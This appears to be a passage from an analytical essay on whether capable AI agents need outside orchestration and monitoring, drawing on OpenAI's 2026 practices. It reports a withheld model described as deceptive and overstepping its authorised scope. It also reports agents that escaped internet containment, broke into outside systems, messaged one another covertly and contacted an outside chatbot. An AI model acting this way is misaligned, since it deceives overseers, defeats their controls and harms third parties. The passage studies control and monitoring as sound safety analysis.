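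The survey doesn't show how often failures happen, because it asked whether people had ever experienced one. Someone who has seen one failure in 2,000 tasks gives the same answer as someone who sees one every morning. The incident databases have the same problem as the posts, and Wang and colleagues say that their counts don't measure how common anything is. Their search also missed relevant cases. They checked 280 of the records it had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that it missed around 230 in all.

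Experiments have the opposite problem. AuthorizationBench's rate of about one in five counts every run, but only in situations built to tempt agents.

### What OpenAI does with its strongest models

The companies that build the strongest models are best placed to test the argument for a single capable agent, so how they use those models is evidence about it. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 agents had found it in 88 hours.

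If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, they did 880,000 hours of work, which would take one agent about a century at the same speed. The team therefore clearly saved time, which is one of the five uses of orchestration. But nobody has reported a comparison run with a single agent or a smaller team, so we don't know whether one agent could eventually have found the solution, or whether the job needed anywhere near 10,000. The problem was also unusually well suited to a large search because a computer could check the finished proof. Companies also have strong reasons to announce successful runs and little reason to announce failed ones, so successes are probably overrepresented here, as failures are on Reddit.

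On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception. The model was also willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of how it reported what it had done. Yet people expected it to be much better at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

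This is a fairly direct counterexample to the hope that agents will stay within their scope as they become more able to work alone. But it involves only one model, the news reports include no scores, and OpenAI had probably changed the alignment training as well.

Because OpenAI withheld the model, its oversteps will never appear in users' posts or in logs of ordinary work. Any study of released models leaves out those that failed their developer's tests, so it can make progress look smoother than it was.

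OpenAI set out its new controls in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A detailed Japanese account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes three stages in a model's life (research, use by staff and public release), with a safety review before each transition. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it thinks alignment alone can't yet be trusted to prevent harm. Its reasons for strict controls at this stage include the 10,000-agent team and the huge number of actions during training that no person looks at individually.

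Two incidents showed that the danger was real. In July, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face. Along the way, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages through an internal file service. On 20 September, an agent in training found a flaw in a network service and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. A monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person was investigating three minutes later, but it took about two and a half hours to stop the work.

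A central system called Control Room can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function, and it doesn't depend on the model processing or following an instruction. Yue had no such system, and one might have saved much of her email, since she spent at least three minutes typing messages to the agent. It would not have saved PocketOS's database, which was gone in nine seconds. Preventing harm that fast calls for limiting what the agent can do in the first place.

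### Needed, useful or prudent

OpenAI surrounds some of the world's strongest models with a lot of software, but this does not prove that the software is necessary. The Navier–Stokes team shows that orchestration was useful for one very large job. The halt system and the reviews show that OpenAI considers them prudent, but a company can sensibly take precautions against things that are unlikely to happen.

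OpenAI seems to take the risk seriously, because its controls are expensive. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that one new monitoring system adds about a fifth to the computing cost of the work it covers, and that OpenAI doesn't plan to pass this on to customers. But OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing breach, and it would have had reason to reassure the public even if its engineers thought the risk was small.

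The September incident is stronger evidence than the spending. A capable model did something its developers had tried to prevent, the containment failed, and software outside the model detected it. For that model in that environment, OpenAI needed outside monitoring to find out promptly, or possibly at all. This doesn't show that a planner or a team of agents is necessary, since monitoring is a different part of the orchestration layer. It also doesn't show that every future model will need the same supervision.

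OpenAI's own arrangements don't settle that question. As a model moves from research to staff use and then to public release, the company relies less on containment and more on the model's alignment, along with classifiers that block dangerous requests. It therefore trusts training to replace part of the earlier containment, but it doesn't rely on training alone. Staff who use its coding agent must normally also use an automatic reviewer, which sends actions that look risky back to them for a decision.

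OpenAI may also be able to supply a rate of overstepping in ordinary work, which the Reddit posts and incident databases lack. It monitors all of its staff's use of models with tools, so it could count how many jobs they delegate and in how many of them the monitor catches an agent overstepping. The rate would leave out whatever the monitor misses, and OpenAI's staff are hardly typical users. But if OpenAI published it for each new model, along with any changes to the harness, outsiders could begin to see whether overstepping declines as models improve.
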